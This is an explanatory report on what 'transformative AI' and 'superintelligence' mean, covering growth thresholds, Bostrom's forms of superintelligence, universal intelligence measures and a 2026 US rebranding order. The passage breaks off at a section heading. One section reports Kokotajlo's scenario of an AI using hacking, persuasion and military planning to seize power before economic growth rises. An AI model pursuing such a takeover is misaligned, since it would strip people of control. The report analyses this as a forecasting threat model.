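# Transformative AI and superintelligence: what the terms mean, and whether AI could outthink governments

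## Where the two terms come from and what each one measures

Transformative AI and superintelligence both refer to artificial intelligence (AI) far more powerful than anything that existed when the terms came into use. Transformative AI is defined by how much it changes the world, with an effect at least as large as that of the Industrial or Agricultural Revolution. Superintelligence is defined by ability, and means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive fields. Forecasters, funders, AI companies and, more recently, lawmakers use both terms, often side by side, and many people expect the two to arrive close together.

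### Origins

The idea of superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, is the older of the two. The statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, since designing them is an intellectual activity. He thought designers would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both before they could build one.

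The current use of the word "superintelligence" comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he used it to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term to far more readers, and later writers usually quote the book's definition.

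The term "transformative AI" came out of philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. The organisation judged a cause partly by how many people it affected and how deeply, and its work on American policy had looked at changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought AI should be judged on a larger scale, against the most important developments in history. He chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which he believed had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. He roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to either of them, or a more significant one. He put the chance of its arrival within twenty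 years at 10% or more, but called the question nearly impossible to forecast.

Defining the term by its effect let Karnofsky set aside some long-running disputes, such as whether a machine could have consciousness or emotions. It also corrected a bias in older terms like "human-level AI", which, as Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone pointed out in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), imply that people should mostly worry about systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. A narrower system could change society just as much, but the older terms make it easy to overlook.

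### Effect and ability

*Transformative AI*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety researchers, makes the same distinction. "Superintelligence" refers to capabilities that an AI may have, while "transformative AI" refers to an AI's effect on humanity's well-being through the world economy, the power of states or international security.

Transformative AI and superintelligence can each occur without the other. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that analyses the scientific literature, generates new hypotheses and designs the experiments to test them. Suppose this system sped up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but was hopeless at negotiating a contract, raising a child or commanding a ship. It would be transformative because of its effect on the world, but it would not be a superintelligence because it would outperform humans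 in only a few fields.

For the opposite case, imagine a company that trains a system better than every human expert in every field, tests it on a computer with no outside connection, takes fright at the results and never switches it on again. The system was a superintelligence for as long as it ran. Outside the building nothing changed, so on Karnofsky's rough definition it was not transformative. (He also offered a more detailed definition, parts of which turn on what a system is capable of doing, and under that version the unused machine might qualify after all.)

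The example is artificial, and few writers expect events to go that way. Karnofsky thought that a system with the abilities of a superintelligence would probably meet his definition, and he intended "transformative AI" as the more inclusive term. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on the subject, says superintelligence is by far the highest bar among the common terms, though AI might clear it soon after the lower ones. The difference still matters when somebody claims that AI has passed one of the thresholds. A laboratory could in principle establish with tests that it had built a superintelligence before anyone else had used it, but showing that a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution had taken place would require looking at economies, armies and the way people live.

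### Other terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches a human across most cognitive tasks, while superintelligence is far above human level. AISafety.info notes that some people use "AGI" loosely and already apply it to Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, because it handles many kinds of task with a single model, whereas most writers reserve the term for systems with at least human-level general competence.

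Whether an AI counts as "human-level" can depend on which people it is compared with, known as its comparison class. A program that translates Finnish contracts into Korean easily beats the median adult, who reads neither language, but may still be much worse than the best professional translator. Good compared his machine with the cleverest person alive. Researchers who ran surveys in the 2010s often asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which Karnofsky quotes as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A comparison class can also be a large organised group, such as a ministry or a company, which is much harder to outperform than any of its members. The capability gap is how far an AI outperforms a given comparison class on given tasks. A statement like "ten times smarter than us" is unclear without both the comparison class and the tasks.

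Machine ability does not rise evenly. An AI with a jagged profile is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. AISafety.info says AI will probably be vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it reaches human level at everything. If so, there may never be a day when AI is simply "as intelligent as a human". It could pass the human level in mathematics years before it can manage a building site as well as a person, for example. A jagged profile also makes it more plausible that AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, since exceptional ability in a few of the right fields might be enough.

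Another distinction, which has no good parallel in human life, is between training an AI model and running it. Training uses large numbers of specialised chips, sometimes for months, to adjust the billions of internal numbers that determine how the model responds. Running the model uses those numbers to compute an output from a new input, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training does. The developer can run copies of the model by loading the file containing these numbers onto as many machines as it can afford.

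Educating another physicist takes about twenty years, but another copy of a model that knows physics needs only a machine to run on, and the chips that trained a large model can then run a great many copies at once. The copies start with identical abilities, but each works on its own input, so what one finds out reaches the others only if that copy or someone else passes it on. An AI's ability can therefore mean the performance of a single copy or of very many copies working together. A single copy might be no better than a good human professional, while a million well-organised copies might do what no human institution could. Whether the million copies together would count as a superintelligence depends on how the term is defined.

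### "Super Intelligence" in American government usage

Since September 2026, "superintelligence" has had a second meaning in the United States that has little to do with Bostrom's. In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, President Donald Trump called for his country to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The next day, an explainer by Croxton (2026) on the news site Defense One, *'Super Intelligence'*, described the proposal as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

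A week later, on 29 September, Trump made it policy by signing Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, reprinted in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting, but agencies do not have to change earlier regulations, contracts or grants.

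Under section 3 of the order, "Super Intelligence" for now covers exactly the technologies that federal law already classes as artificial intelligence. The statutory definition, in section 9401 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, includes any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It contains no comparison with human ability, so a program that recommends films now counts as Super Intelligence in federal usage. The White House already uses the term this broadly on its website, where *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* includes a scheme to bring "SI literacy" to schoolchildren. On the day he signed the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies also signed a voluntary "Accord on Super Intelligence", which concerns controls and audits for the most advanced models. Because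 official documents use the term in both ways, readers have to work out from the context which kind of system is meant.

The order has had little legal effect so far. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter advised companies that the order changes no statute, places no obligations on private parties and contains no penalty. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* raised a longer-term concern that federal terms could increasingly differ from those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes, which still refer to AI.

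The definition may change. The order gave the president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose legislative language for a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" and assess whether it should modify, expand upon or supersede the existing definition of AI. As of 4 December, the press had not reported a published proposal. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, since the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be public, as Arnold & Porter noted. Only Congress can amend the statute, and the November midterms gave the Democrats majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Even a successful bill might not bring the legal meaning closer to Bostrom's, because the order asks for a definition that reflects the capabilities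 in its opening section, which describes systems that "amplify human ingenuity" and doesn't mention surpassing human beings across the board.

On the day the 60 days ran out, Trump got angry at a Fox News presenter who had said "artificial intelligence" on air. He wrote on social media that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Paul Atkins, "will soon be making that term mandatory", in a post printed in the Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. The SEC regulates companies that sell shares to the public, so such a rule would reach well beyond the government's own staff. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), SEC staff could issue guidance or question companies whose filings keep the old term. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking with an analysis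 of costs and benefits, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech under the First Amendment. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave any details of the plan.

None of this affects the older literature or the argument about what very capable machines might do. In the rest of this report, "AI" means artificial intelligence in general, and "superintelligence" has its older meaning of an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive fields. The American official term is written with capitals and as two separate words.

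The remaining sections cover three questions about what AI could do, which is separate from what it would want to do. The first is what "transformative AI" and "superintelligence" mean, defined precisely enough to apply to a difficult case. The second is whether AI could outmatch governments, companies and other institutions, which already combine the abilities of thousands or millions of people. The third is how large the gap between machine and human ability could become.

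## Transformative AI: definitions by effect on the world

Karnofsky's rough definition of 2016 requires a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He thought this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a detailed definition with three conditions, any one of which is enough:

- AI systems could do all the work of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that people later widely credit as the main driver of such a transition.
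- AI systems could perform, without human help and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or over 50% of total world wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

Systems that could replace half the world's workforce at a competitive price would meet the condition on jobs even if no employer had bought them, but a surveillance system would qualify only if it were actually the main driver of a transition. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

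Defining transformative AI by its effect rather than its abilities also suited his forecasting. He saw many possible paths to a change on this scale, and only some of them involve reproducing most of what a human brain does. A forecast of human-like AI would have left out the rest. He also wanted his organisation to consider the benefits and risks of narrower systems, which might differ from those of a superintelligence.

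Terms that define AI by its abilities have since become looser, which is another reason for Karnofsky's choice to define it by its effects. Ajeya Cotra, who worked with him at Open Philanthropy, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that venture capitalists tend to apply "AGI" to GPT-5 or something even weaker. People then see that little has changed and conclude that AGI isn't a very big deal. A definition by effect avoids this mistake, because AI that has changed little does not yet count as transformative.

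According to a note by Open Philanthropy, most people new to the definition of transformative AI thought of a much smaller change than the one it describes, perhaps because of talk of a "4th industrial revolution". The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the original Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars and the supposed second and third industrial revolutions.

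### Growth thresholds

Cotra's 2020 draft report on biological anchors used estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast when transformative AI might arrive. She needed a definition she could measure, so she defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever that was profitable. In an AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described the same threshold as the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25.

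Cotra's main example is what AISafety.info calls a "virtual professional", a program that can do most remote jobs. She told AXRP that a program that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as cheaply and as quickly would cross the threshold if it appeared today. She thought a somewhat less capable program might also be enough. It could be superhuman at things people are bad at and have gaps elsewhere, as long as its many copies automated a wide enough range of tasks.

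*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses a similar figure. It defines "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product (GWP), the world's total economic output, whether or not AI is the cause. Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave strong grounds for dismissing Cotra's forecasts, as it would if growth were sure to stay near 3% a year until 2100.

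An economy that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. That is a little over 23 years at 3% growth (0.693 / 0.0296) and about 2.6 years at 30% (0.693 / 0.262).

| Annual growth | Time to double | Output after ten years, if it starts at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 231 years | 103 |
| 3% | 23 years | 134 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 619 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 |

Cotra's doubling times of 25 and 2.5 years correspond to growth of 2.8% and 32% a year, and the second rate is slightly above Davidson's bar for explosive growth. Davidson reports her threshold as roughly 20–30%, so growth of 25% would count as transformative on his reading of Cotra but would not count as explosive. Growth this fast would be unfamiliar. A child born at the start of 18 years of 30% growth would see the economy become more than a hundred times larger before turning 18.

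Nothing like this has happened before, but growth has risen tenfold more than once. In the long-run estimates that Davidson used, growth in gross world product first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. But output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Davidson gave both trends some weight, and gave more to the recent one when forecasting the near future because its data are better.

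He had an explanation for both. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth accelerated. Around 1880, richer families began to have fewer children, which broke the link between output and population, and growth became steady. AI that could substitute very effectively for human workers, in research as well as production, would restore the feedback loop, because higher output could pay for more AI systems. Many standard growth models also predict explosive growth if machines can replace labour this well.

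Davidson considered several objections, including diminishing returns to research, tasks that resist automation, and the absence of explosive growth in any part of today's economy. Some of the models also imply that output becomes infinite in finite time, which is impossible. In the most comprehensive expert survey he could find, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. However, the organisers had not asked about explosive growth or mentioned advanced AI, and the respondents did not consider themselves specialists in such long forecasts. Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was also plausible.

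### Automating research

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky described one kind of AI that he believed could be transformative, which he called PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"). He defined it as AI systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be a single system or a collection. He imagined that developers might train some AIs to write papers, others to check the papers for errors or judge their originality, and "manager" AIs to allocate the work, without any of them needing to be an AGI.

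PASTA is defined as an ability, with no minimum for how much it must speed up science. Karnofsky expected the effect to be explosive because PASTA could find cheaper ways to make more PASTA, which would remove the shortage of human minds that now limits innovation. But the automation could arrive piecemeal over many decades, with growth staying close to its present rate.

Much of the argument depends on the word "all". In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky named this as the weakest part of his case, because AI might automate only 99% of what scientific and technological progress requires. The remaining 1% could limit how much progress speeds up. Suppose the steps of a research project must happen in sequence, and AI completes some instantly while people take as long as before on the rest. If AI takes over steps that used to fill 99% of the time, the project goes 100 times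 faster. At 90% it goes ten times faster, and at 50% twice as fast. More staff could shorten the remaining steps in some projects, but not in a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

### Smaller transformations

Many authors use "transformative" for AI whose effects would fall well short of an industrial revolution. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collect several definitions, including Allan Dafoe's "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which sets no scale for "radical". They therefore propose three levels of transformative AI. At every level the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources available. Electricity meets this condition because getting rid of it now would disrupt hospitals and trade and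 very likely cause catastrophic loss of life.

Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain or sector, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. The authors thought that wider use of existing surveillance technology, or drone swarms, could already do this. Their middle level, "transformative AI", covers changes broad enough to affect most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A general rise in productivity would be one sign of it. Radically transformative AI would be as broad, but also extreme enough to alter the measures of human progress themselves or reverse social trends that had seemed permanent. They equate this level with the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

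Of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels, only the radical one matches Karnofsky's meaning. A minister who says AI will be "transformative, like electricity" is using the word correctly by their middle definition, but is predicting much less than Karnofsky had in mind.

### Hard cases

A virtual professional that firms everywhere adopt, and that makes the world economy grow by 30% a year, is transformative under all of the definitions. The definitions differ on capable systems that something prevents from having their full effect, and on systems whose effect does not appear in economic statistics.

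If a laboratory built a virtual professional and governments forbade companies to use it, these definitions would classify it differently. The system would meet Karnofsky's condition on jobs, which depends on what AI could do, but not his rough definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would count it at one of their levels because they deliberately included "potential" in all of them. Cotra's definition is harder to apply because it assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable. If that means profit before legal penalties, the system would be transformative. Otherwise, it could stop being transformative if fines were heavy enough to make it unprofitable everywhere. The system would not meet Davidson's threshold, which depends on actual output.

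Such a ban is plausible. A reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* points out that AI would probably have to take over many forms of management to have a transformative effect, and doubts that politicians, voters and ethics committees would allow this without intervening. The reader concedes that cars, aeroplanes, electricity and computers all spread with relatively little regulation at first.

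The opposite problem arises if AI ends human control of the world without first making it richer. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that AI might take over before economic growth accelerates, and that forecasters therefore rely too much on growth. A system that excelled at hacking, persuasion and military planning could in principle seize power within months, while economic figures changed little from the previous year. Few people would deny that this transition was as significant as the Industrial Revolution, so it meets Karnofsky's rough definition, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's radical level allows for the reversal of seemingly permanent trends. It does not meet Davidson's threshold. It might meet Cotra's if the system would have increased growth tenfold in ordinary employment, but a system with a few dangerous skills and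 little commercial use would not meet hers.

Slow change poses a similar problem for definitions that rely on a growth threshold. If the world economy grew by only 1% a year for 150 years, output would reach about four and a half times its starting level. AI could take over most decisions in government, business and the armed forces during that period without growth ever approaching that threshold.

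Under most of the definitions, many modest systems could together count as transformative AI. Cotra referred to "a software program or set of software programs", and Karnofsky allowed PASTA to be a collection of systems. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone noted that past revolutions seem to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with other social factors, and that AI is itself a method for producing such a cluster, from language processing to robotics. But it would be hard to decide when transformative AI had arrived and how much of the change it had caused. If ten thousand specialised programs, cheaper energy and a wave of new factories together produced rapid growth, an economist could reasonably call AI either the main cause or one of several.

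GWP leaves out some gains because it adds up what people and governments buy at market prices. A family that pays £2,000 a year for a tutor contributes £2,000 to measured output. If the family switches to a free AI tutor that teaches better, that contribution disappears even though the child learns more. The family may spend the money on something else, but the statistics won't record the better teaching. Some gains of this kind could still count towards Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's radical level, since their measures of progress include health, social well-being and people's own sense of well-being as well as economic growth.

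GWP can also hide rapid growth in one place. In a discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure, since growth would presumably accelerate in a few countries first. If countries producing a quarter of the world's output grew by 30% in a year and the rest grew by 2%, GWP would rise by only 9%.

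### Is the term too vague to forecast?

"Comparable to the Industrial Revolution" is a hard standard to apply. World output rose less than threefold between 1760 and 1840, the usual dates for the revolution in Britain, and roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Total growth has therefore been greater in the computer age than in the Industrial Revolution, and software arguably brought about a comparable transition. Anyone who accepts that would have to conclude that transformative software arrived decades ago.

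Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that economic historians attach so much importance to the Industrial Revolution because it began self-sustaining and accelerating growth, which one historian called a phase transition. On this view, the test of a transformative technology is whether it breaks the growth trend, rather than how much total growth it produces. Computers do not pass, because output per person in the leading economies has kept growing at about the same rate as before computers existed. This test narrows the definition usefully, but it doesn't state how sharp the break has to be. An abstract for their *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* calls the term "poorly defined and often used ambiguously".

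Timing also makes these definitions hard to apply. Open Philanthropy suggests that the eventual effect of the Industrial Revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, though most of it came later. No one could have confirmed this at the time. Developments in AI might similarly "lock in" a transformation long before it shows up in the figures.

The people who introduced the term acknowledged that it was not very precise. Karnofsky called even his detailed definition "far from precise" and meant it to help readers judge for themselves whether transformative AI had arrived. Asked by AXRP's interviewer whether a definition that ignores what the program does might be too abstract, Cotra agreed that this was a drawback. She valued the definition because it isolated what she and her colleagues cared about without a debate over whether it would be one program or many. For her forecast,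 she used a more concrete milestone, the point when it would become affordable to train a single model that, copied and deployed everywhere, would bring about the transition. A later Open Philanthropy report on the speed of AI progress extends Cotra's framework to forecast AGI, which it defines as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks.

Other forecasters use economic growth to describe the pace of change. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling the transition slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Kokotajlo describes this test as widely adopted. Even a "slow" transition implies average growth of about 19% a year over the four years.

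It is therefore fair to call the term vague when somebody gives a date for transformative AI and cites only the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. That criticism applies much less to a growth threshold, which statisticians could check from published figures. But a growth threshold leaves out a takeover that happens before growth rises, and any benefits that people do not pay for.

### From better tools to more output

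Capable machines alone are not enough to affect the world economy. To study how much of AI's potential effect is lost, economists divide work into tasks and model what happens when AI does some of them faster. If the tasks complement one another, the slowest limits total output. Philippe Aghion and colleagues, and more recently Charles Jones, have shown that in that case, fully automating some of the tasks with AI raises output by only a limited amount.

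Software development offers a good test, since programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write and edit code alongside the developer; and agents that complete an assigned task on their own. The economists matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to AI.

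Developers with all three kinds of tool made about 180% more commits, which are sets of changes saved to a project. They worked on about 50% more projects but published only about 30% more releases, the packaged versions that other people can use. The drop from lines of code to releases was even steeper, as agents working alongside developers increased lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the work people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of each stage and the human effort the next stage needs. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value near zero means extra code is almost worthless without extra reviewing.

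In a simplified version of their model, releases depend equally on code *C* and human review *H*, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, releases equal (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code while review stays the same raises releases by 21%. As code grows without limit, the first term vanishes and releases approach 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, an increase of only 26%. The real ceiling may be higher, because their full model has several stages and newer tools also help with some of the later ones.

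Released software affects people's lives only once they use it. The economists also examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new applications had risen overall since mid-2025, though it had changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen on any of the four, and a growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

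The study is observational, and developers who adopt AI may differ from others in ways that matching does not account for. Several checks support its findings, including similar activity in the two groups before adoption and placebo tests with coding tools that do not use AI. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. Not every economist would expect the gains to start so high. A randomised trial in 2025 by Joel Becker and colleagues, which Demirer and colleagues cite, found that AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19%. The pattern in publishing, by contrast, looks familiar. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

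These results describe AI that speeds up part of a job, whereas Cotra and Davidson were considering AI that could do nearly all of it. A virtual professional would review the code as well as write it. Economists who model that situation disagree more about where the bottlenecks would be than about whether they exist. Pascual Restrepo separates work that limits growth in an economy with AGI from "accessory" work that does not. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model a race between automation and capital accumulation, in which inputs that nobody can increase, such as land, may hold back growth even as AI approaches AGI.

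## Superintelligence: definitions by comparison with people

A usable definition of superintelligence has to specify which people a machine must outperform, on which tasks, and by how much. Most published definitions cover nearly all intellectual tasks, but the people used for comparison range from an average adult to tens of thousands of experts working together. Few definitions give an exact margin.

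Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term for any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". "Virtually all" excludes a program that is brilliant at only one thing but allows a few gaps. "Humans" could mean typical people, the best people or people working together, whereas in 1998 Bostrom had specified the best human brains. He did not quantify "greatly", and he left open how the intellect is built and whether it has conscious experiences.

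### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms by the source of its advantage over people. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His main example is a detailed simulation of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Its ideas need not be better than a person's, and it would still have to wait for physical processes. To a mind running ten thousand times faster than ours, a two-day wait for a bacterial culture to grow would feel like nearly 55 years.

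A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general fields. It does best on problems that divide into parts, such as checking a million chemical compounds for toxicity, and gains less on problems that one mind has to consider as a whole. Bostrom requires the collective to outperform every existing cognitive system, including universities, companies and the scientific community, whereas his general definition of superintelligence refers only to humans. Without this stricter requirement, any organisation that can do what no single person can might count.

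A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compared the difference in intelligence to the one between people and other animals. A chimpanzee couldn't do algebra even if it had a thousand years or a thousand companions to help. Similarly, a quality superintelligence might easily solve some problems that people could never solve, however many tried and however long they took.

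He thought that a superintelligence of any one form could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so all three might be able to achieve the same things in the long run. In the short run, they would have different strengths. Quality is the hardest of the three to recognise because there is no agreed unit for it, whereas we can measure how much faster than a person a mind runs and count the members of a collective.

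### A universal measure of intelligence

"Greatly exceeds" would have an exact meaning if intelligence could be measured on a scale that applied to people and machines alike. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In words, they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that observes and acts, and an environment is anything it can act in, from a coin-guessing game to a hospital, together with a rule that turns results into numerical rewards. Their formula is:

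Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*

- Υ(*π*), the capital Greek letter upsilon, is the intelligence score of the agent *π*.
- *E* is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate. The total reward available in each is at most 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of environment *μ*, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
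- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.

The score is therefore a weighted sum of the agent's results in every computable environment. The weight halves with each extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count most. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simplest and 0.2 in the other two scores 0.119. An agent that earns 0.5 in the simplest and 0.9 in the other two scores 0.092, although it does far better in two of the three.

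Legg and Hutter justified this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. The objection matters in practice because the environments people care about are complicated. Simulating a hospital would take a very long program, so running a hospital superbly would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

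The ranking can also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. If another language described the first environment above in 5 bits and the second in 3, the second agent would score 0.129 and the first 0.053. Changing the language alters *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, but even a few bits can change the weights enough to reverse the ranking.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, has the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. It then calculates how each possible course of action would turn out under each program, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its particular world and learns from experience as efficiently as the theory allows.

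No one can build AIXI or calculate the score exactly. There are infinitely many environments, and no program can work out *K* for all of them. Proving that a program is the shortest one that simulates an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, including some that might run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that there is no general way to tell which programs will finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable". A computer could get closer to the true score the longer it ran, but there would be no general way to tell how close it was. Legg and Veness therefore built a prototype test that estimates the score from a sample of programs, and tried it on several simple agents.

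The formula also makes no reference to people. It covers the widest possible range of tasks and could express any difference in ability, but someone would still have to decide how high a score counts as superintelligent. No one has measured a person's score, and the uncertainty about the weighting would affect that score too.

### Better than any person, or better than all of them together

*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, offers a more practical scale based on percentiles of human performance. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult. An "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system, the top level, outperforms everyone. The paper rates narrow and general systems separately. It classes the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, and reserves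 "artificial superintelligence" for a system that is superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

A percentile scale can't measure how far a system exceeds the best human. A system slightly better than the leading specialist in every field would reach the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale, and so would a system that did in a minute what takes those specialists a decade. Only the second clearly meets Bostrom's requirement to exceed human performance "greatly".

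The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans by a significant margin on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing it. As quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill in Congress, they wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it.

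"All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together. The first reading is more natural and much easier to meet. An AI that was better at biology than any living biologist might still achieve less than all of them together. Either reading works for a public warning, but a regulator enforcing a ban would need to know which one applied.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also compare superintelligence with individual people in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They define it as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and "steering", their word for choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. They limit the comparison to problems on which it is possible to do substantially better than people. Noughts and crosses, for example, always ends in a draw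 with perfect play, which a bright child can learn. No mind could play much better than that child, so no mind could meet a definition that required it to far outperform people at every task.

*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from the essay *Keep the Future Human*, disputes the idea that there is a human level, because people vary enormously at any given task and an AI's strengths may not go together the way a person's do. The essay therefore defines "full" AGI as AI that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts. No human has ever had such a range, which the essay compares to the combined abilities of a large group of experts. It defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms collective human expertise, with a "bare baseline" of a large number of well-coordinated AGIs running at a hundred times human speed.

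These labels overlap. A system slightly better than the best human at everything counts as a superintelligence for Morris and colleagues, but only as a full AGI in *What are AGI and superintelligence?* Two people who disagree about whether superintelligence is five years away may therefore expect the same system and disagree only about what to call it.

### DeepMind's bar of tens of thousands of experts

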